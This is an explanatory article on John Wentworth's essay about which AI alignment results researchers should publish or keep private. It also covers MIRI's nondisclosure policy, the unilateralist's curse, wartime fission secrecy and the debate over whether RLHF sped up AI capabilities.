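# John Wentworth's "Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research"

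## Why would alignment researchers keep their results private?

John Wentworth published "Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research", an essay on secrecy in AI safety, on 27 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not they are safer. Some results advance both, and Wentworth wanted a rule for deciding whether to publish such results or keep them private.

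Wentworth is an independent researcher who works on the theory of agency (what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them) and of abstraction (how a few summary facts can stand in for many details). He presented the essay as a set of models he used for his own decisions, warned that he did not much trust his own judgment on security, and asked readers to argue with him. He advises that most theory can be published openly because almost nobody will use it, that researchers should keep work that directly advances capabilities to themselves, and that only rare results need guarding against spies. In August 2026, LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index page for the topic, listed the essay with 74 points from readers' votes and 31 comments.

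### How safety research can speed up AI

Alignment researchers might keep their results private because those results could also help someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many alignment researchers think that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to give it the right ones, so anything that brings AGI closer leaves less time to solve that problem. Wentworth thinks that the hard, useful parts of alignment research are largely about understanding intelligence itself, which people trying to build AGI also want to understand.

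The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, had discussed this question four years before Wentworth. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, used two analogies to describe how the research might turn out.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers ordinarily store numbers to limited precision, and small errors arise as they calculate. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the true value lies between 3.9 and 4.1. An ordinary square-root routine takes 4 and returns 2, while the interval version returns roughly 1.97 and 2.03, so the user knows how wrong the answer could be. Developing this method takes careful thought about error, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Soares thought that if alignment theory is like interval arithmetic,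 and gives AI a desirable property without giving it more power, MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible.

The other analogy is probability theory, which isn't enough on its own to distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. An engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. But the people who discovered machine learning used probability and statistics to do so, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. If alignment theory is similar, publishing it could open new lines of capabilities research, and the benefit of sharing it widely is much less clear.

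Soares did not know which analogy fitted MIRI's work, and he thought it very hard to find out in advance, since nobody can easily predict which other ideas an insight will lead to. He found it quite plausible that concepts good enough to make alignment tractable would also boost capabilities. This would matter less if the deep learning of the day was already on the brink of AGI, because new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares would not commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near.

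These are arguments by analogy, and neither Soares nor Wentworth gave an example of an alignment theorem that had sped up AI. Conjecture, an AI safety company with engineers on its staff, published its own secrecy policy two days after Wentworth's essay. The company took it for granted that some employees would find ways to make AI more capable while researching alignment.

### What counts as an infohazard

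Such a result is usually called an "infohazard", short for "information hazard", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in a 2011 paper quoted on LessWrong. An information hazard is the risk that a true piece of information will do damage if it gets out, either directly or by helping somebody who wants to do damage. Bostrom meant the category to be broad, and his subtypes range from story spoilers to information that helps an enemy. One subtype, the "attention hazard", is closely related to Wentworth's subject. MichaelA (2020) explains in *What are information hazards?* that it arises when someone merely points to a potent idea, even one already in print. This shortens an adversary's search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm. On this view, a public result can still be fairly safe if nobody draws attention to it.

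Two weeks before Wentworth's essay, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to how alignment researchers were using the word "infohazard". In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to separate information that harms the person who learns it from information that harms everybody if it spreads. A spoiler is the standard example of the first kind, because a reader halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear the ending. A recipe for a more powerful AI doesn't harm the engineer who reads it in this way, and the engineer may well profit from it. Yudkowsky complained that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for personally harmful information, and he did not want them attached to the more mundane task of keeping dangerous technical knowledge from spreading.

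Bostrom coined the term, and his definition covers both cases, so it supports the usage Yudkowsky was correcting. But the word was ambiguous. Conjecture called it "underspecified", explained both meanings, and kept using it for ideas that would bring AGI sooner. A separate word for the collective case, "exfohazard", came into use, and Thane Ruthenis had put it in the title of a LessWrong post by December 2022, but it has not replaced "infohazard". Below, "infohazard" means true information whose spread may cause harm, which in practice is nearly always an idea that would speed up capabilities research.

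### MIRI's policy of November 2018

MIRI had worried about publication for some time. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalled that the organisation "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and Salamon noted that it involved no practical engineering.

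In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit. This reverses the normal practice in science, where researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. The policy applied especially to a programme MIRI had begun in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to the trial-and-error training behind modern machine learning. Soares described the programme's aims but said MIRI would not share the technical details anytime soon.

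Soares gave five reasons, three of which have little to do with danger. One was that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction. Another was that its ideas were still half-formed, and he doubted that sharing them would help anyone much. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, hundreds of pages of intuitions about electromagnetism that became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Third, he thought the researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they didn't have to stop to write expositions or defend their hunches to a wide audience.

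The remaining two reasons concern capabilities, though much of the emphasis is still on the researchers' state of mind. Soares thought it reasonable to fear that MIRI's insights might help capabilities research, and reported that people at MIRI thought more freely when they could set that fear aside. He added that under a norm of openness, a cautious researcher has to judge whether an idea is safe before mentioning it to a colleague. The new policy let colleagues discuss the idea immediately and leave that judgment until somebody proposed releasing it, which helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

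The evidence for this came from researchers who told MIRI that their brainstorming went further and wider at closed retreats and in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside, except perhaps after a long and irritating bureaucratic process. Elsewhere, many of them flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Soares's explanation was that people who look only for ideas fit to share with everybody will also shut out the much larger number that are only probably safe, and the deep insights may well be among those.

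This is testimony from people who believed in the project, with no count of ideas and no comparison group, and people might have spoken more freely in a quiet room with no audience even without the secrecy rule. Some outside readers did recognise the effect. In the comments under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), the LessWrong post that announced the policy, David Manheim wrote that it resonated with him because people working on biosecurity similarly avoid discussing how to prevent an attack, in case the discussion gives someone the idea. Ben Pace, another commenter, was persuaded more by the value of working undistracted, which Soares had treated as minor.

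Soares spoke of "potentially very long delays" before MIRI shared its results, because he wanted time to see where each insight led, which is hard to predict five or ten years ahead. MIRI could decide later which findings to develop further, aiming to advance protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. It could also choose whether to share each finding with the general public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares conceded that delays leave others less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort rediscovering it. He expected secrecy to hamper collaboration, hiring and fundraising substantially, but still predicted that research would go significantly faster overall.

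Soares remarked that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction", and concluded that MIRI would lose little by keeping such work to itself. Wentworth saw much the same indifference but concluded that a theorist risks little by publishing. Which of them is right depends mostly on whether the few interested readers are more likely to help with alignment or to build something dangerous.

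### What became of the research and the policy

The secret programme did not last long. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December, Soares said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling the programme back and looking for "new angles of attack".

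The causes Soares considered for the slowness did not include secrecy. Nobody knows how the same people would have done if they had worked openly, so his complaint about slowness does not show that he was wrong to forecast that the policy would speed things up. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether there was anything dangerous to protect, since they have not seen the technical work.

MIRI kept the policy after the programme stopped going well. In the December update, it said that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and warned that what it published was not representative of its work as a whole. The exceptions were theoretical and included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner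 can consider.

By January 2024, MIRI had ranked policy and communications above research in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and set out to win an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that MIRI would continue some alignment research and expand the research team to "communicate better about our results". This suggests a looser attitude than in 2018, but he did not mention the nondisclosure policy.

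The same update contains a reason to relax secrecy, which Bourgon did not spell out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some people at MIRI think it more plausible that somebody could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. By Soares's 2018 reasoning, this should weaken the case for withholding theory on capabilities grounds, because the theory would have less time to affect capabilities.

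MIRI's leaders have since become public campaigners. In December 2024, MIRI told supporters that it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). In September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand electronic copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to mark its first anniversary. This doesn't contradict the earlier silence, because a warning that AGI is dangerous gives an engineer very little help in building one.

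### A call for shared rules

MIRI's policy applied only to MIRI. On 21 September 2020, Kosoy published a LessWrong post titled "Needed: AI infohazard policy", asking for guidelines that alignment researchers in general could use. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to settle these questions alone. Organisations might have internal rules, but as far as she knew they neither shared nor coordinated them, and policies that each look sensible in isolation can together produce a bad result for everyone.

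Kosoy wanted criteria for what to publish, somewhere to ask for advice, and a procedure for handling results too dangerous to release, including who should be told and which experiments were acceptable in secret. She thought some results might be worth publishing even if they brought AGI sooner, because they improved the odds of a good outcome. She also thought most results should be public while no single group could build a safe AGI by itself, but that the case for secrecy would grow once one group might manage it.

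The replies showed how hard such rules would be to write. One commenter doubted that any policy written in advance could sort ideas that are by definition unexpected, and suggested discussing each case with a few senior colleagues. The same commenter noted that there are many options between keeping a result secret and making it well known. For example, a researcher could post a paper without advertising it, as Wentworth later recommended for most theory. Another participant proposed grading a result by how far it advanced each ingredient still needed for powerful AI, but realized that a list of those ingredients might itself be an infohazard, and that keeping the list secret would make the guidelines much harder to debate.

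The sharpest disagreement was about who should help decide what to withhold. A commenter argued that alignment researchers would be unwise to settle this among themselves, because the decision affected the much larger community of AI researchers, whose work was a big part of the problem. Rules imposed from outside tend to make people defensive. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and that of other alignment researchers. She wanted to withhold things from the wider AI community in particular. Most of that community did not share her assumptions about the risk, and she believed that most of its work was actively harmful.

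## What does Wentworth advise researchers to publish and to withhold?

Wentworth expects that when a theorist publishes a result, usually nobody will be interested. He calls this the "nobody cares" model and thinks it is the main reason alignment theory doesn't speed up capabilities research. His stricter rules are for results where a lack of interest would not be enough to prevent that speedup.

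### The "nobody cares" model

Wentworth estimates that the median paper gets roughly no citations except from its own authors, and that the median number of people who make any effort to use it is zero. He cites no data for this. He also says the "memetic reproduction rate" of a typical idea is below one, meaning each person who picks it up passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. If ten people read an essay and every two readers tell one new person, five more people hear of it, then two or three more, and the idea stops spreading after reaching about twenty.

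Some of this theory could help capabilities researchers, but they are indifferent to it, which Wentworth attributes to the theory-practice gap. Most theoretical ideas do very little when someone tries them, including most of those that sound good to intelligent people. The useful ones typically take months of work, often need further insights, and may depend on components that nobody has built yet. Clever ideas that don't easily work are especially common in machine learning, so engineers are right to wait for evidence. The gap slows down anyone who tries to apply an idea. It also limits how many people hear of the idea, because practitioners pay little attention to ideas that nobody has made work.

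Wentworth's own research illustrates the gap between theory and practice. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 for finding "natural abstractions" in simulated worlds, meaning summaries of a system that very different minds would all find useful. The algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate such abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and failed, although a narrower version worked well on a neural network that generates images. He had privately expected to need about three years for the core theory and another five to put it into practice. The missed target is an imperfect measure of the difficulty, since he also spent much of the year on conferences and on training new researchers. Still, if a theory's inventor expects to need five years to make it work, a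 stranger is unlikely to do so in a month.

A flashy public demo can end this protection by showing practitioners that somebody has already put the theory into practice. Reputation can end it too, because people will look at untested theory if its author has high status or a record of interesting work. Wentworth concludes that theorists mostly needn't worry about privacy if they don't publish flashy demos, have little name recognition outside alignment, and do work that won't immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

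Wentworth admits that a researcher who relies on obscurity has to stay obscure, at least until the earlier work is clearly harmless. If a theorist publishes ten papers that nobody reads and then a spectacular demo, new admirers may go back and read the papers. The theorist may have to keep the demo secret or give up wider fame. Wentworth thinks this will rarely matter, because most early theory turns out to be unimportant for capabilities. But the researchers it does constrain will be those whose work turned out to be unusually important.

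The other weakness is that if the wrong person does take an interest, nothing else stops them from using the result. Wentworth accepts that risk when a result has only indirect implications for capabilities, but not when it would give capabilities a large and immediate boost.

### When to keep a result to yourself

Wentworth's policy is not to publish work that would directly or immediately advance capabilities, and possibly not to tell anyone about it, depending on how direct the advance looks. This is his "keep it to yourself" model. Obscurity keeps the number of interested readers small, but he wants nobody to try such an idea publicly, because even one person might find a large gain and produce the flashy demo that brings in everyone else.

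He doesn't think this calls for elaborate security. He still expects a result of this kind to add only marginally to capabilities, not to produce a powerful AGI straight away, and he worries about it spreading publicly. He thinks it wouldn't matter much if a government's surveillance programme read his Google Docs, because a spy agency that steals a secret has no reason to publish it.

### When to worry about spies

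The "active adversary" model covers research that someone might deliberately steal. Wentworth thinks researchers need this much protection only if an adversary is plausibly likely to notice the research and it might also allow very large, immediate capability gains, without a significant gap between theory and practice.

He expects both to be true very rarely. In 2022 he doubted that any spy agency had a world-class machine learning laboratory, and thought that even one that did would ignore most theory for the same reasons everybody else does. Spying is also expensive, and a random theorist is probably not worth an analyst's time. A theft would be a serious problem only if it let the agency build dangerous AGI by itself.

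Wentworth declines to explain how to keep secrets from such an agency because he doesn't think he is very good at "this kind of paranoia". He had already warned readers about his judgment on security. He posted the essay partly because he had seen no adequate discussion of the subject, but it is least helpful for the most dangerous results, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Three invented examples

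Suppose a theorist proves a theorem about abstraction that gives the conditions under which a few numbers capture all the information one part of a system contains about a distant part. The theorem might eventually help someone design a better AI, but nobody can use it in a neural network right away. By Wentworth's rules, the theorist should publish it if they are little known outside alignment and have no demo.

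Wentworth treats his own work this way, openly discussing several results of this type in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (John, 2025). One is the Telephone Theorem, which holds that information can travel a long way through a system only if the system approximately conserves it. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon wipe out almost everything an observer knew about individual molecules, but the total energy is conserved and stays useful for prediction.

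Suppose the same theorist finds a small change to the training procedure that lets a neural network reach the same performance with a tenth of the computing power. An engineer could test this in a day, so the theory-practice gap is tiny, and one successful test would be a flashy demo. The theorist should keep it private, but ordinary discretion is probably enough unless the saving is so large that it would put AGI within reach of a government that stole it.

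A near-complete design for AGI is the hardest case. If engineers could build from it without much further research, it clearly offers the very large and immediate gain that Wentworth has in mind. Taken literally, though, his rule requires protection from spies only if they are likely to notice the design, and an unknown theorist who has told nobody may not attract them. One careless conversation could change that, so it would be sensible to take precautions before spies show any sign of interest. If the design is only a sketch that needs years of further discoveries, it is much closer to the theorem.

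### Ideas that several people have

If several people have the same idea, any of them can release it, so the least cautious will decide for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Wentworth notes that the person who decides will tend to have an unusually low estimate of the risk and an unusually high tolerance for it.

Suppose ten researchers independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that somebody releases it. For N people with an error probability of p each, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Halving everyone's error rate to 5% still leaves a 40% chance of release. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten had read the same misleading argument and would make the same mistake together, the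 chance would fall towards 10%.

The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). They show that the problem can arise even when everyone wants what is best for the world and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. They recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Talking to the others may help, but discussing a dangerous idea may itself be risky.

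A researcher can also set a higher bar without talking to anyone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of one, and so does the error in each person's estimate. If only one person could act, that person should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only on an estimate above 1. A researcher who suspects that three others have had the same idea should therefore want a much stronger case for publishing than one who is sure that nobody else has had it.

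Wentworth mentions the curse mainly to argue that it matters only for ideas that many people have, and that such ideas probably can't stay secret for very long anyway.

The trouble with this reply is that the curse can be strong even in a small group. Bostrom and colleagues also consider an action whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, so each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it good. With only four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Four people might well be able to keep a secret if they all understood the danger.

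Physicists faced almost the same situation in 1939. They had just learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom, and a bomb might be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish their findings on this. Only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, one at Columbia University and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Columbia agreed to delay its papers, a group in Washington promised to hold back future ones, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. But in April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Within weeks, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about it.

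The French published partly because they believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and thought that papers passed privately between laboratories in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Their doubt that secrecy would hold is close to Wentworth's argument, and it was partly self-fulfilling, because their own decision to publish ended the secrecy. Weart judges that the plan had come "within an inch of success".

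The physicists were better at keeping results secret in 1940. Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. By the summer, a committee of physicists was vetting American papers on fission for the journals, without government involvement.

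It is uncertain how much this achieved. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilárd, more cautiously concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because that project was far behind for other reasons. Alignment researchers who post on public forums also have no war to persuade them to withhold results, as the physicists did, and no small group of journals through which nearly all the important papers pass.

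Wentworth is probably right about ideas that are already common among researchers. But he judges too quickly when only three or four groups have an idea, because secrecy is still possible then and any one of them can break it. That may well have been the usual situation in a field as small as alignment theory was in 2022.

The curse is also easy to abuse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues' argument, observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop others from acting. The calculation assumes that the idea is harmful, which is often what is in dispute.

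### Old ideas, colleagues and mixed results

Wentworth thinks it is usually fine to discuss an idea that someone has already discussed publicly. One more mention adds little, and if the idea hasn't caught on by now, it probably doesn't spread easily. He makes an exception for people with a very large following, who could make an overlooked idea widely known.

Wentworth worries that a well-meaning colleague might run a program that should never be run. Alignment researchers have no reliable way to tell a safe program from a dangerous one, and few are careful about what they run on their computers. Wentworth says he certainly isn't. He is less worried that colleagues will leak a secret, because doing so would ruin their reputations.

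Fear of disgrace doesn't deter people who believe that speaking is the responsible thing to do, though. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction might be possible and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and came to think it was responsible to speak. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

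For research that might serve both alignment and capabilities, Wentworth advises going by whichever use is obviously greater. He thinks this is clear in the large majority of cases, and sees little point in inventing roundabout ways a piece of alignment work might help capabilities. This saves researchers a lot of worry, but it fits awkwardly with his opening claim that the hard, useful parts of alignment naturally produce insights relevant to capabilities, since that claim implies that the best alignment work should be the hardest to classify.

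Specialists can also miss a connection that is obvious to others. In June 1940, while other physicists were holding back their papers, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published a paper describing the first step toward making plutonium. According to Weart, they were studying elements heavier than uranium and hadn't seen how their work related to fission.

Wentworth expects most secrecy to be temporary because he thinks few ideas will have a dramatic effect on capabilities. A researcher can usually keep a worrying idea private just long enough to test it on a limited problem. For example, the inventor of the training trick could try it on a small network and stop worrying if it failed.

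### How this differs from MIRI's default

Wentworth would publish theory unless he saw a direct danger, while MIRI's 2018 policy was to withhold results unless MIRI saw a specific benefit in releasing them. Both defaults seem to have little downside because practitioners are indifferent to the research, and a paper that nobody reads neither helps nor harms anyone.

Wentworth asks whether a result would advance capabilities directly or immediately, whereas Soares worried about where it might lead much later and treated many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". The theorem about abstraction easily passes Wentworth's test, but it could take years to pass Soares's.

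Soares also thought readers were getting little from MIRI's papers. He kept meeting people who had read some and deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research.

Wentworth's rules would probably have let MIRI publish much of what it withheld. Soares wrote that most outsiders would consider the new research of academic interest only, and that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. If so, the research offered no flashy demo and no direct gain in capabilities, and the only remaining concern is that MIRI may have been too well known to count on being ignored. But MIRI could release a withheld result later and could not take back a published one. This favours MIRI's default of withholding results if the long-term danger is real and the delay doesn't do too much damage to alignment research.

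## Does obscurity keep alignment research from speeding up AI?

Several readers argued with Wentworth in the comments. They mostly accepted that the typical practitioner ignores alignment theory, but doubted that this was enough to make publishing it safe.

### Readers who know what to look for

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, worried about a few pioneers who work on the next big idea in AI long before it arrives and look for insights where most people don't. He didn't much care about the many engineers who follow whatever is fashionable. He compared AI research to a race to build the fastest man-made object. A train holds the record, a competitor is building a better train, and the newspapers follow the contest. Meanwhile, somebody has thought of building a rocket but can't get the prototype to work without better heat-resistant tiles, so that person will be reading the obscure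 literature on tiles.

Byrnes's pioneer can tell which untested idea deserves attention without a flashy demo. Even if the idea spreads poorly, it only has to reach that one person, who is looking for it.

Wentworth largely conceded the point. He already thought that AGI would most likely come from pioneers of this kind. He looked for reasons his own work might still be safe from them, but didn't find enough to be confident. So little technical work on abstraction exists that anyone looking for it could easily find his. A pioneer who spent a few days on it could probably recognise useful theory without a demo.

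One consolation was that such a person would probably also have come across a lot of writing about the dangers of AI. Byrnes replied that he takes insights from the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker while ignoring what they say about alignment, and that other people could read him the same way.

Byrnes's ideal rule is much stricter than Wentworth's. A researcher would work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and withhold every result that lies on it, even those that look useless today. Byrnes admitted that working out the path is hard. Anyone who could do it reliably would be close to knowing how to build AGI, and anyone who got it wrong might publish dangerous results and withhold harmless ones. The rule therefore doesn't help an ordinary theorist much, but the objection behind it still stands.

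### Results that add up

Wentworth's rules also apply to one result at a time. A commenter pointed out that this could go wrong even for a researcher who follows them perfectly. Most theoretical results look doubtful, so the researcher publishes 95% of them. Eventually the researcher has a new insight and sees that, combined with the earlier work, it would clearly make AI more powerful. The researcher keeps the insight secret, but the rest is already public, and somebody else who looks at it from the right angle may post the missing 5% without thinking. The commenter had no solution.

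Another commenter thought this could happen through a long chain of other people's work, with the original author contributing only a small part. The alignment field would probably grow enormously within a decade, and someone in it might eventually produce the flashy demo. Growth would also help ideas spread. If each reader passes an idea to 0.5 people on average, ten initial readers eventually become twenty. At 0.9 they become a hundred, and above one the number has no natural limit.

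Wentworth thought publishing had a small effect. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed to build something would shorten the average time before anybody outside his circle built it by maybe 10%, and that publishing all of them without a flashy demo would shorten it by maybe 20%. He compared the research to a software library. Nobody uses a library that is 95% complete, and a programmer who needs the same function will probably start from scratch. Even a finished library attracts few users if nobody shows it off.

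These are guesses with no data behind them, and they are hard to reconcile with what Wentworth conceded to Byrnes. A programmer who knows exactly which function is missing is the most likely to find an obscure library and finish it. Wentworth accepted the core of the objection, that his work is most likely to help capabilities in the same worlds where it is useful for alignment. So he is most likely to regret publishing in the worlds where he might otherwise have succeeded.

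The commenter also asked what would happen if alignment researchers needed a flashy demo to attract support, which would lead outsiders to go through their old papers. Wentworth answered that money is a good substitute for attention, and that hundreds of millions of dollars were probably already available for a worthwhile project. He didn't expect to have to persuade an existing lab to adopt a solution, because he thought any team able to solve alignment could easily build AGI itself.

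A toy model that Soares published in the same month shows how even a 10% reduction could be fatal. Soares supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many researchers, for example 180 people over five years. The other 100 consist of four strands of 25 years each, which extra staff can't shorten because the steps within each strand must be done in order. If AGI is 26 years away, alignment researchers can finish with a year to spare.

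Suppose Wentworth's idea is the last piece missing for AGI, so that AGI arrives as soon as outsiders get the idea to work. A 10% cut then leaves 23.4 years and a 20% cut leaves 20.8, both too short for the 25-year strands. Any cut of more than about 3.8% would leave too little time.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If AGI also needs some other component that will take 26 years to develop, having Wentworth's idea sooner won't make AGI arrive sooner. Most theoretical results probably either have to wait for a slower component like this or play no part in AGI at all. Publishing may also speed up the alignment work. Even in the bad case above, publishing would be worthwhile if open discussion shortened each 25-year strand by at least 6.4%, to 23.4 years.

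Soares was mainly arguing against people at AI companies who justify capabilities work by saying that it helps alignment a bit. He felt much better about niche theory, partly because it makes progress on the serial steps. The other reason, which is close to Wentworth's own premise, was that most machine learning researchers are paying attention to other things, so they would be less likely to rush to use a breakthrough that a theorist accidentally leaked. Soares still wanted theorists not to publish large advances that were especially likely to bring AGI closer. He noted that when unusual research does speed up AI, it is more likely to do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

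### Is it enough to be better than average?

One commenter brought up a rule of thumb that would let researchers avoid most of these forecasts. Under this rule, researchers would publish anything with a better ratio of alignment to capabilities than the average of all current research. Almost any paper with some alignment in it would pass, because a lot of research, such as work on computer hardware, is purely about capabilities.

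The commenter wasn't sure the rule was right, and a small model in the same discussion shows where it fails. The notation here is a reconstruction. AI arrives when the world's research has produced C units of capabilities, and it is safe if that research has also produced at least A units of alignment by then. A paper adds x units of capabilities and y units of alignment. All other research yields r units of alignment per unit of capabilities.

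Without the paper, the world has rC units of alignment when AI arrives. With it, other researchers produce only C − x units of capabilities before AI arrives, so total alignment is y + r(C − x). This is larger than rC if y/x is greater than r, which is the rule of thumb.

Suppose C is 100, A is 50 and r is 0.5. Without the paper, the world reaches exactly 50 units of alignment and is safe. A paper with x = 1 and y = 0.45 changes the total to 0.45 + 0.5 × 99, or 49.95, and the AI is unsafe. The paper advances alignment, but it does harm because it replaces other research that would have advanced alignment slightly more.

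The rule changes if researchers know A and C but are unsure about r. Without the paper, the world is safe if r is at least A/C. With the paper, it is safe if r is at least (A − y)/(C − x). The paper helps if it lowers this threshold, which it does when y/x is greater than A/C. A/C may be much higher than r, the world's actual ratio.

For example, suppose A/C is still 0.5 but the best guess for r is only 0.3. The same paper, with a ratio of 0.45, is now well above average. It raises the expected total from 30 to 30.15, still far below 50, so the paper makes no difference if the guess is right. It could matter only if r turned out to be very close to 0.5, and then it would do harm. Another comment reached the same test by asking whether a paper solves a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capabilities problem.

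Wentworth didn't accept that improving the ratio was enough, because the world can improve it and still fail. He suspected a better version of the rule existed but didn't know what it was. The model also treats research as interchangeable units, which the commenter who proposed it called dubious. In Soares's example of the problem, a thousand extra hours of work that anybody could have done later don't make up for losing a year needed for work that must be done in sequence. Nobody knows how to measure x and y for an actual paper, either.

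### What happened at the AI companies

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is a history that draws partly on his own time at DeepMind and OpenAI. He argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more powerful over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers use these judgments to train it to give answers people prefer. Several alignment researchers worked on this as a first step towards supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. It also made language models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those of a 175-billion-parameter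 GPT-3 model. Ngo accepts that this may exaggerate the benefit, because developers had trained InstructGPT to suit the same labellers' tastes.

Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Much of WebGPT went into ChatGPT, which a researcher on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

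Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his role in this work at OpenAI. He argues that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can make progress on harder ones, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same components. He thinks other companies would have developed RLHF eventually, and that training on examples of good conversations would have made ChatGPT about as successful. He attributes its success more to the fact that ordinary people could easily talk to it and had not realised how good language models already were. He made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

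A commenter there estimated that ChatGPT alone brought about $10 billion of extra investment into capabilities research, and thought RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano replied that the public would have discovered what language models could do fairly soon anyway, so it made no sense to attribute all of that money to one decision.

Christiano is probably right that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, but it is harder to say how much later. Ngo points out that the people most likely to have done it instead were also alignment researchers, at DeepMind and Anthropic, and that many of them were telling themselves somebody else would do it if they didn't. An estimated speedup of a few days may be reasonable for one person's contribution but greatly understate the whole group's.

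This doesn't refute Wentworth's claim about obscure theory, though, because RLHF was engineering, done on working language models by companies with the money to turn it into a product. Little gap remained between theory and practice, and ChatGPT was a very flashy demo. Under Wentworth's rules, a researcher with such a result would have kept it private.

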